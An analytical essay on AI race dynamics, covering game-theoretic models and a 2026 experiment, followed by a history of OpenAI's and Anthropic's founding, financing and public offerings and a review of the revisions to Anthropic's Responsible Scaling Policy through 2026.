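Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were ignorant of their own capability, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. That is a poor description of companies that now sell AI systems and publish their test scores. Keeping capabilities secret would also make trust and agreements harder, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge. Hidden warheads caused the same problem in the missile talks.

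### Adding luck to the race

The result about information depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes that assumption. In its model, two states race to build a dangerous military technology, and the state with the lower score can still win. A parameter called decisiveness, *m*, sets how much a lead raises the chance of winning. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning at *m* = 1, 62% at *m* = 5 and 99% at *m* = 50. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the one in *Racing to the Precipice*.

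Learning about a rival can now make a race safer or more dangerous. States compete less when they find they are far apart, but cut safety drastically when they find they are close. In a simulation with µ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, public information was more dangerous than private information when *m* was above 6, and safer below that. Races are therefore likely to become more dangerous as a technology matures and researchers learn exactly what it takes to succeed. The practical lesson is less discouraging than the original one, because openness helps while success is still largely a matter of luck.

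Emery-Xu and colleagues use the early missile race as a historical example of private information. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages," and the US Air Force believed the Soviets were far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly, and when it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 ICBMs and the Soviet Union had 4. The episode shows that a mistaken fear of being behind can speed up a race, but it provides little evidence about whether engineers skimped on safety, which is what the model is about.

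They also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's precautions count as much as the winner's, each side gets only part of the benefit of its own caution, so both are less cautious. In the earlier example with two ignorant teams, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 75%. This version is closer to the AI industry, where companies that are behind also release systems.

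The behavior of the side that is behind, the laggard, also depends on how hostile the rivals are. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found that if the rivals are only moderately adversarial, or if the laggard is not very capable, the laggard will not use a risky technology unless it catches up. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. Such a pact could sometimes hold without outside enforcement.

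Better safety methods do not always lower risk, because a team can use them to go faster at the same level of risk. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which models this trade-off between safety and performance, warns that technical safety research alone may not be enough. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) found that subsidizing safety-conscious developers also does not reliably promote safety when they are only slightly more careful than their competitors.

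### Races with many rounds

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses evolutionary game theory, in which players copy strategies that have done well for others instead of calculating the best one. Developers race over many rounds. A safe developer gives up some of its payoff each round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer gives up nothing and moves faster, at speed *s*, but has a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. Some developers are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others start safe and then copy their rival's last move.

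When the race is short, the final prize matters far more than earnings along the way. If everyone is unsafe, prizes arrive *s* times as fast, but only a fraction 1 − *p* of them survive. Being safe is therefore better for the group when *s*(1 − *p*) is below 1. If *s* is 1.5, that requires a setback risk *p* above 33%.

But safe behavior spreads by imitation only when the risk is much higher. Suppose a developer is equally likely to meet a safe or an unsafe rival. A safe developer gets half the prize on average against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets *s*(1 − *p*) against a safe rival and half that amount against an unsafe one. Safe developers therefore do better on average only if the risk *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), which is 78% when the speed *s* is 1.5.

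When the risk of disaster from unsafe development is between 33% and 78%, imitation leads all developers to act unsafely, even though they would all be better off acting safely. At a 60% risk, a group of unsafe developers earns only 60% of what a safe group would. Above 78%, developers act safely without any rules. Han and colleagues conclude that below 33%, regulation would do harm by slowing useful work.

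That last conclusion depends on whose welfare counts. The calculation includes only the developers' payoffs. Some tests included setbacks that spread to other racers, but none included people outside the race. A 30% chance of disaster may be worth taking for a developer but unacceptable to the people the disaster would harm.

In a long race, earnings along the way matter more than the final prize, and the safe and copying strategies usually win. In each round of the model, others may also discover a developer's unsafe behavior, in which case the developer loses that round's earnings. This risk has little effect in a short race, but in a long one it can make unsafe development rare.

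### Whether anyone would prefer to stop

None of the teams in these models can decline to build the technology. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) asked whether firms would join a race they expect to end badly. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks. If total resources stay the same, adding firms increases both speed and risk. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though the expected value of reaching AGI is negative. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

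In the same model, firms can slow down if one of them convincingly commits to being more careful. Its rivals then feel less pressure and become more careful too, which can leave all of them better off. Giving each firm more resources can also improve safety when there are few firms, but it makes things worse when there are many.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, reaches a more hopeful conclusion about two players who can each build or pause. Let *W* be the value of winning, *D* the size of the loss in a disaster and *p* the probability that a player who builds causes one. If the other side pauses, building is worth (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD* and pausing is worth 0, so a player prefers to pause when *p* is above *W*/(*W* + *D*). If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%.

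Game theorists call this situation a stag hunt. Each side will hold back if it is sure the other will, but would rather build if the other builds. Restraint and racing are both stable, so the difficulty is assuring each side that the other has stopped. The argument also depends on how leaders weigh *D* against *W*. One commenter pointed out that some leaders may hope advanced AI will save them from dying of old age, which would make *W* very large.

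### The 2026 experiment

Evidence on how people behave in such a race is scarce. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people through the online platform Prolific, and 340 finished. Participants played in pairs, each acting as a company developing a technology. They earned £2 for taking part and up to £5 more depending on the results.

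In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. They each earned 1 unit if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the average race should last nine rounds. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

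Unsafe choices created a risk of losing everything earned in the race, but only for players who won or tied. The risk equaled the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. This table shows the expected earnings of players who made the same choice in every round.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
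|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

In the 10% group, both players do slightly better if both always choose Unsafe, so individual and joint interests don't conflict. In the other two groups, two Safe players earn far more than two Unsafe ones. But a player can exploit a rival who always plays Safe by choosing Unsafe once, which gives a winning lead of half a step. In a nine-round race with a 60% maximum, that single choice carries a risk of less than 7%.

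Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that their attitudes to risk, measured in a separate gambling task, would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, players in both the 60% and 90% groups chose Unsafe 56% of the time. Players in the 10% group, which the researchers added later, chose it 64% of the time. The difference is fairly small (about a third of a standard deviation) and may partly reflect who took part, since 69% of the 10% group came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group.

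The main findings come from a later, exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people. A player whose rival had just chosen Unsafe had about 2.4 times the odds of choosing Unsafe next, which would raise an even chance to about 70%. Players who chose Unsafe in the first round were also somewhat more likely to do so later.

Some of the rival's apparent influence may come from pairs in which both players were inclined toward Unsafe from the start. In an analysis that gave each pair its own baseline, the odds that a player who had just chosen Safe would switch to Unsafe were only about 1.3 times as high after the rival played Unsafe as after the rival played Safe, and the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057).

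The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless, as the paper's title claims, is even weaker than the evidence that they copy a reckless rival. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third (p = 0.048). But this effect was not statistically significant without a control for the player's first move (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates point the other way, with those ahead more likely to choose it again.

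The experiment also cannot show how much of the risk-taking came from competition, because nobody played alone. The unsafe option paid more in every round, whatever the rival did, so some players may have chosen it just for the money.

To interpret the results, Fernández Domingos and Han built a small evolutionary model with four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that copy the rival's last move, one starting Safe and the other Unsafe. When players strongly favor whatever earns more, always Unsafe dominates at a maximum risk of 10%, the copier that starts Unsafe dominates at 60%, and the copier that starts Safe dominates at 90%. Always Safe does not survive at any of these levels. Two copiers that both start Unsafe keep playing Unsafe, because each copies the other.

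The model fits the data best with much more randomness than that. At that setting, a player comparing two strategies picks the one that earns 50 units more only 62% of the time. The model reproduces the pattern across the three groups, but with so much noise that the fit is weak evidence that participants followed these four strategies.

### Whether companies would behave this way

A real company has reasons to be careful that these players did not have. It can be sued, lose its reputation or lose customers who want a reliable product. The risk of being sued is easy to add to the original model as a penalty that the winner pays if it causes a disaster. For the race with a 50% chance of disaster, repeating the calculation with a penalty worth half the prize gives a safety level of 0.83, so the chance of disaster falls to 17%. A penalty equal to the whole prize reduces it to zero.

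Liability deters a company much less when the damage is worth more than everything the company owns, because bankruptcy limits what it can lose. Liability is therefore better at preventing accidents that a company would survive than the disasters that race models are mainly about.

Customers are a similar case. A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI arms race* argued that developers must be safe in at least some respects for their systems to work in the real world. This is surely true of faults that customers notice, such as a system deleting their files. Preventing those faults improves a company's position in the race, so the formula *c* − *s* is wrong for them. But customers can't easily tell whether a company has spent an extra month testing for a danger that has never occurred, so it can drop that kind of precaution without losing sales.

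A company's reputation for safety depends on whether outsiders find out about its unsafe behavior. In the model by Han and colleagues, exposure discourages unsafe behavior in a long race but hardly matters in a short one. AI development looks like a long race, since companies have sold one model after another for years without anyone winning a final prize. But companies that believe AGI is close may behave as if the race were short, and the prospect of a scandal will then restrain them less.

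*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI experts also considered developers less vulnerable to AI risks than users and the general public. In a three-round Delphi study in late 2025, 272 experts gave anonymous ratings, saw one another's reasoning and could then revise their answers. They typically rated developers moderately to highly vulnerable, because of liability, reputational harm and regulation, and rated users and the general public highly to extremely vulnerable. They assigned responsibility for preventing the harm mainly to developers and governments, and gave little of it to users and the public.

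Competitive dynamics, a race that leads developers or states to release unsafe systems, was one of three risks tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5. Experts estimated a 16.6% chance that it would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as they were. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or a financial loss above $100 billion, which is a much lower bar. The 16.6% figure reflects expert opinion rather than a measured frequency.

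With "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks, the estimate for competitive dynamics fell to about 7%, one of the largest drops among the 24 risks in the study. The experts seem to have thought that fairly ordinary measures could greatly reduce the risk from competition. Saeri and colleagues deliberately left those measures unspecified, so the experts may have imagined quite different policies. Saeri and colleagues argue that voluntary action by developers would not be enough, because a company that slows down bears the loss itself while most of the benefit goes to others.

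## Companies founded to make AI safer

OpenAI and Anthropic chose to enter a race, unlike the teams in a race model, which are in it from the start. The founders of both companies argued that their presence would make the race safer. Five decisions followed from that argument, beginning with OpenAI's founding in 2015 and ending with Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026. By then the two companies had promised their suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars.

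### OpenAI's founding, 2015

In 2014 Google bought DeepMind, then the best-known laboratory working toward general-purpose AI. In May 2015 Sam Altman, the president of the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. He thought that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first." The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI. OpenAI's announcement of December 11, 2015 described a nonprofit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return."

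OpenAI's founders could have paid for safety research without building a laboratory. Musk had done so in January 2015, when he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. They could also have pressed for regulation, which Altman had publicly supported that year. But grants would not have given them any say in how Google built its systems, and no such law was expected soon.

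This first step was easy to undo. OpenAI had no shareholders, so it could have closed without owing anyone a return. Its backers had pledged $1 billion, but it later said it had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

### The capped-profit company, 2019

In 2018 OpenAI's researchers calculated that the computing power used in the largest AI training runs was doubling every three to four months. Donations could not keep up. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit arm, explaining that it would need to invest billions of dollars and that "no pre-existing legal structure we know of strikes the right balance" between raising capital and serving its mission. The nonprofit kept control, and the first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July.

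If OpenAI had remained a pure nonprofit, it would have had to work with smaller models and let others lead. It had accepted in principle that it might let another project lead. In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. But the charter left OpenAI to judge whether a project qualified.

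The new evidence about costs makes this step look more like learning than drift. It was also much harder to reverse, as the nonprofit's board found after it dismissed Altman as chief executive on November 17, 2023, for not being "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to quit and join Microsoft, and within five days OpenAI had agreed to bring him back. The board had the legal authority to remove Altman, but keeping him out would have meant losing most of OpenAI's staff.

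### Anthropic's founding, 2021

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with six former colleagues. The company's 2021 charter, quoted in Willison (2026), gives its purpose as "to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI" for the improvement of humanity. Amodei (2026) explains this purpose in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* by arguing that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI, so a careful company could lower the risk from the whole industry "compared to what it would be if we didn't exist."

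Paul Christiano, another OpenAI researcher, left at about the same time and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that worked on safety without training frontier models. Anthropic argued in a 2023 statement of its views that the most serious safety problems might appear only in very capable systems, and that researchers therefore needed access to such systems to make progress.

At first the company tried to have that access without speeding up the competition. Singh (2026) writes in *Anthropic* that the founders kept their model, Claude, from the public because they feared starting a race. OpenAI started that race when it released ChatGPT in November 2022. In a 2023 statement published the month it released Claude, Anthropic still wrote that "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress." It justified the release by noting that the gap between Claude and the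 best public systems had narrowed.

This baseline shifts, because Anthropic was judging Claude against the latest products on the market. The comparison was also sensible, because withholding a model no better than its competitors would have protected hardly anyone. But a year later Anthropic announced that Claude 3 Opus outperformed its peers on most common benchmarks, which is hard to reconcile with the wish it expressed in 2023.

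### The end of OpenAI's profit cap, 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI said it once again needed more capital than it had imagined, and that investors at this scale wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness." In a letter to employees in May 2025, Altman wrote that the profit cap had made sense when it looked as if one AGI effort might dominate, but not in "a world of many great AGI companies." Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI to make AI safer, was one of those companies, and the competition it added became one of OpenAI's reasons for removing the cap.

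OpenAI completed the restructuring on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit kept the power to appoint the board. An earlier plan would have ended its control, but OpenAI dropped that plan after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The nonprofit also received about 26% of a new public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Microsoft held about 27%. OpenAI could have kept the cap and raised less money. SoftBank, for example, had agreed to invest $40 billion but could cut that to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year.

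To restore the cap, OpenAI would now have to take something away from holders of ordinary shares. It also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Of the five steps, this one best fits the definition of drift. In 2015 OpenAI had promised to work free of any need for financial return. Ten years later its investors had unlimited claims on its profits. Its stated reasons for the change were raising money and keeping up with competitors, not that the cap had made AI less safe.

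### Anthropic's public offering, 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic announced a confidential draft filing that gave it "the option to go public." It went public on November 19 and raised more than $81 billion, the largest initial public offering (IPO) ever, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86*. On its IPO website, Anthropic presents itself as a company dedicated to securing AI's benefits and "mitigating its risks."

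Anthropic could have stayed private for some time. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, read the prospectus for *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) and found that Anthropic had raised about $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. But that money alone could not pay for all the computing power the company had ordered.

Going public added shareholders but gave them little control. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people the company affects and against its public purpose. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elects most of the board. A single share held by the founders carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Outside investors therefore cannot force Anthropic to put profit first. But under Delaware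 law only stockholders can sue to enforce this balance, not members of the public who think the company is neglecting them. Mowshowitz also points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

### $900.9 billion in commitments

Anthropic's suppliers constrain it more than its shareholders do. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports, from the amended prospectus of November 10, that Anthropic owes $900.9 billion under purchase agreements and leases, mostly for computing. Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest is due from 2031 to 2045.

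The total had been $895.4 billion in the November 2 amendment, which Rijo (2026) describes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Anthropic's revenue from July to September was just under $17 billion. Four quarters at that rate would bring in about $68 billion, slightly less than Anthropic owes suppliers for the year.

Anthropic must pay much of the money even if the computers sit idle. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) puts the minimum owed at $276.2 billion, with $121.3 billion due to Google, $110.0 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Anthropic's customers have made few such commitments, and many can cut their use or leave with little or no notice (Herrera and Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Anthropic says in its prospectus that it must grow its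 customer base and "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

Anthropic depends heavily on those customers, as a rough calculation shows. If revenue stayed at its level of July to September, the company would take in about $288 billion by the end of 2030. With its $131 billion in cash and the $81 billion from the offering, it would have about $500 billion, enough to cover the $451.6 billion but with little left for salaries and other expenses. If revenue fell by half, it would be about $95 billion short, not counting those expenses.

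Each contract was still reasonable when Anthropic signed it. Data centers take years to build, and a company that orders too little capacity loses customers to rivals. The alternative to long contracts is renting at short notice, which costs far more. Anthropic lost $567 million on its operations between July and September, which it blamed mainly on $5.0 billion of short-term computing and $2.0 billion of charges for matching employees' donations. Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans around a scenario of unusually slow growth, near the 10th percentile, so that it can pay its suppliers even if demand is lower than expected.

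The contracts do not require Anthropic to train ever more capable models, so it could rent the computers to customers or use them for safety research. But in the first half of 2026 it spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and development and only $2.4 billion on serving customers. If it stopped developing new models, it would have to find paying work for most of that capacity while its aging models competed with newer ones from rivals. A slowdown could also cost it funding. Google can tie $30 billion of its investment to revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

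Amodei writes that if Anthropic ever came to believe AI could not be built safely, "we would stop." Stopping in 2021 would have disappointed a few investors, but stopping today would probably bankrupt the company and damage its suppliers' finances. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) notes that other companies finance their data centers on the strength of Anthropic's promise to pay. Anthropic can still take shorter pauses, and it delayed its next large training run by at least six weeks that November, but a long pause that other companies don't join is nearly impossible.

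### The race to the top

Amodei argues that all this is worth accepting because a careful company at the frontier changes how the others behave, an effect he calls a "Race to the Top." Other companies can adopt the safety techniques it publishes. Its good practices attract talented people, which pushes rivals to match them. Its public analyses of risk help society oversee the industry. He says this does not mean building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI.

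He also describes a "real tension": the leading company can pull others up with more force, "but being ahead also accelerates the field." He still thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy, because the company has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

Amodei's main evidence comes from hiring. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom chose it because of some responsible practice. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says that after a few do, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is plausible because AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers. But Amodei heads the company that benefits, and he doesn't name examples or measure what the rivals went on to do.

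Published safety frameworks offer better evidence because anyone can check the dates. In September 2023, Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied safeguards to the capabilities of its models. OpenAI published a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. The same month, sixteen companies at a summit in Seoul promised to publish their own frameworks.

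But Anthropic was only one of several influences. The British government had asked leading developers to set out their safety policies before its summit in November 2023. The idea of such policies also owed much to the evaluation team at Christiano's Alignment Research Center, which published its own explanation of them the same month as Anthropic. The center trained no frontier models, yet it helped create the best example of the race to the top. A company still had to be willing to adopt such a policy first, as Anthropic was.

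The influence has since weakened, or at least has not reached every company. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that companies outside the leading group remained far behind on basic transparency. By July 2026, according to the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), OpenAI led in risk assessment and Meta was improving, while Elon Musk's xAI had fallen from fourth place to seventh. The index's reviewers also noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all gradually reversed earlier bans on military uses. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented the same index as evidence of a general retreat.

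If companies copy each other's good practices, they can also copy decisions to abandon them. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a "vicious cycle" in which looser commitments speed up development, giving companies a reason to loosen their commitments further.

### The critics

On November 18, 2026, the day before the offering, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The short statement accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while the company "races to build it first." It also accuses Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees while quietly weakening its pledges, and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company." More than 1,000 people signed it within a week.

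Anthropic's own prospectus supports part of the accusation. Mowshowitz reads it as a business plan centered on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, and without which Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals. In the prospectus, Anthropic also treats a deliberate slowdown as something the whole industry must do together. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned in September after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, similarly complained that both companies care more about beating each other and foreign competitors than about safety (Fortune, 2026).

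Many kinds of people who distrust Anthropic signed, but the list of signatories does not suggest an alternative. It includes the founder of the campaign group PauseAI, who wants development to stop, and Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, who wants it to go faster. Several others run AI companies. The signatories can agree that Anthropic's reputation is undeserved and still disagree about whether closing it would make the world safer.

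Mowshowitz raises a narrower objection that is harder to answer. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he writes that Anthropic is running two races at once, one to superintelligence and one to the top, and drawing its rivals into both. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers Anthropic's "top" woefully inadequate. He likes the effect on hiring but suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead rivals about how much the practice matters.

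He also points to a concession in Amodei's essay, that a company can lead a race to the top from second place, though with less force. The history of the frameworks supports him. When Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was ahead of anything Anthropic sold, yet OpenAI and Google followed with their own within eight months. So the strongest evidence that good practice spreads comes from a time when Anthropic was behind. Amodei could reply that a company too far behind would lack both the models to study and the money to hire. That is a good argument for staying close to the frontier, but a much weaker one for advancing it.

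### The world without these companies

Whether Anthropic has made AI safer depends on how much sooner dangerous systems will arrive because of it, how much an extra year of preparation would have reduced the risk, and how much its example and research lower the risk from the whole industry. Suppose the chance of a disaster would be 20% without Anthropic, and each additional year of preparation cuts that chance by a tenth. If dangerous systems arrive two years sooner because of Anthropic, the chance rises to 24.7% (0.20 ÷ 0.9²). Anthropic would then have to reduce the risk from the whole industry's AI by 19% to bring the chance back to 20%.

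The table gives the reduction needed to break even under other assumptions.

| Time lost because of the company | Each year of preparation cuts risk by 10% | Each year of preparation cuts risk by 30% |
|---|---|---|
| **Six months** | 5% | 16% |
| **One year** | 10% | 30% |
| **Two years** | 19% | 51% |

These results don't depend on the starting figure of 20%, so people who disagree about how dangerous AI is could still agree on whether Anthropic helps. Amodei is right only if rivals would probably have reached the same point almost as quickly without Anthropic, or if extra time is worth little. His critics' view requires that Anthropic has brought the danger substantially closer, or that its influence is mostly apparent rather than real.

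Race models don't settle whether founding a safety-focused company reduces risk. In *Racing to the Precipice*, an extra team can raise the risk, but the model assumes the newcomer is no more careful than the others. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a careful firm can make its rivals more careful too if its commitment is convincing. The 2026 retreat from pledges makes such a commitment less convincing.

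The release of ChatGPT is the closest thing to a natural experiment. Anthropic held Claude back and the race began anyway, which suggests that one company's restraint delays a race by only a few months. But OpenAI started the race, and it was also founded by people worried about AI. In November 2023 The Atlantic reported that OpenAI had hurried ChatGPT out partly because it had heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. Google had built a conversational model by 2021 but kept it from general release until ChatGPT put the company under pressure. Without OpenAI, the public race would probably have started later, perhaps by a year or more. How much that would have delayed the underlying research is far less clear, since Google had invented the transformer, the design behind all these models, in 2017.

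The two foundings also need to be judged separately, because founding Anthropic could have been right even if founding OpenAI was a mistake. In 2015, OpenAI's founders were comparing their plan with a world in which Google led almost alone. By 2021, OpenAI was already competing with Google, and Anthropic's founders could only choose whether to join the race.

Some of the missing facts are obtainable. Internal records at Anthropic's rivals would show whether they changed a safety practice because of Anthropic or because a government asked, and court cases have already made many of OpenAI's early emails public. The value of an extra year of preparation is much harder to estimate, because it depends on which safety problems remain and whether researchers can solve them before dangerous systems exist.

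## Anthropic's safety policy and its rivals' competitor clauses, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's case for staying at the frontier depends on its willingness to hold back when its models become too dangerous. It put that willingness in writing in September 2023 as the Responsible Scaling Policy, which it has since revised eight times. Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2. The company publishes each version with a changelog, so outsiders can follow the changes one at a time.

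### How the policy was meant to work

Early versions of Anthropic's policy consisted mainly of if-then commitments, promises to apply specific safeguards, or to stop, if a model reached a specific capability. Anthropic called that level of ability a capability threshold and grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. In 2023 its models needed only ASL-2 safeguards.

Under one threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a model that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon required ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic had to make the model hard to misuse and protect its weights, the numbers produced by training, from criminals, terrorists and corporate spies, who could use them to run a copy.

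If Anthropic could not show that a model was safely below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. If the ASL-3 safeguards were not ready, Anthropic could use temporary ones that gave the same assurance. If those failed too, it had to withdraw the model or, where the problem was security, delete the weights. It also had to pause training any model at least as capable until the security was in place.

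The policy changed what Anthropic did at least once. In May 2025 the company could no longer make a good case that the risk from biological weapons was low, so it activated ASL-3. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 of the policy, believes that without the policy Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) explains that building this resistance needed help from many teams with other priorities, and that the policy gave them a common goal.

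### Eight revisions

The table sorts the main changes based on the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and the texts themselves. A change counts as loosening if it removed a duty or limit, and as tightening if it added one.

| Version | Loosened | Tightened | Neutral or mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2.0** (October 2024) | Autonomy threshold became a checkpoint; testing interval doubled; safety buffer dropped; ASL-2 security narrowed; competitor clause widened | Threshold for AI research added; written reports on capabilities and safeguards; more outside advice | Fixed tests replaced by a general case that a model is far from the thresholds |
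| **2.1** (March 2025) | Promise to define the next level's tests in advance dropped | Threshold for helping state weapons programs added | AI-research threshold split in two |
| **2.2** (May 2025) | More insiders excluded from ASL-3 security | | |
| **3.0** (February 2026) | Pause commitment dropped; security against states became an industry-wide recommendation; nuclear and radiological weapons removed | Risk Reports; Frontier Safety Roadmap; sabotage by AI systems added as a risk | New commitments that depend on competitors |
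| **3.1** (April 2026) | | | AI-research threshold reworded; Anthropic's freedom to pause stated |
| **3.2** (April 2026) | | Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | |
| **3.3** (May 2026) | | | Threshold for novel weapons redefined |
| **3.4** (July 2026) | Fewer employees see full Risk Reports; reports may be up to 30 days out of date | Anthropic must disclose each redaction | AI-research threshold revised again |

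Some of these labels are debatable. For example, the new weapons threshold in version 3.3 is harder to reach in one way and easier in another. In version 3.0 a model had to "significantly help" an expert team, and now it must be able to replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists. But the weapon now only has to be capable of damage comparable to that of COVID-19, rather than far beyond it.

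The rules Anthropic loosened were mostly those that limited what it could do or specified how well it had to protect its models, while the rules it tightened mostly concern what it must write down and who gets to read it. The new thresholds of 2024 and 2025 were exceptions because they called for stronger safeguards, but version 3.0 turned the most demanding of those safeguards into recommendations.

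### Testing, tests in advance and insiders

In version 1.0, the ability to survive and replicate without human help was enough to require ASL-3. Version 2.0 made it a checkpoint that would prompt more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic explained that it had originally wanted a threshold in place while it learned more about the threat, and that it no longer thought this level of ability justified ASL-3. By version 2.2 the checkpoint was the ability to complete a wide range of software tasks lasting two to eight hours. When a model reached it, Anthropic would "aim to have met (or be close to meeting)" the ASL-3 security standard.

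In its October 2024 review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had finished its latest tests three days after the three-month limit. Some tests had also left out basic techniques that can reveal more of what a model can do, such as letting it reason step by step. After the missed deadline, Version 2.0 extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing. That reason was fair, because a poor test can miss a dangerous ability no matter how often Anthropic repeats it, although a three-day delay hardly called for another three months.

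The safety buffer had a similar history. Anthropic tested its models each time their effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) grew fourfold. Version 1.0 required the tests to flag a model while its effective compute was still a sixth of the dangerous level. A model that had just passed could therefore grow fourfold before its next test and reach only two-thirds of that level. But Anthropic had not designed its tests in one area to establish that buffer, and it concluded that the science could not support such a precise figure. Version 2.0 replaced the number with informal forecasts.

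In version 1.0, Anthropic also promised to define the tests for each level by the time it had models at the level below. It dropped this promise in version 2.1 because dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups, and promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. This reasoning is sensible as a description of the technology, but the change meant that Anthropic activated ASL-3 without having specified what ASL-4 would involve.

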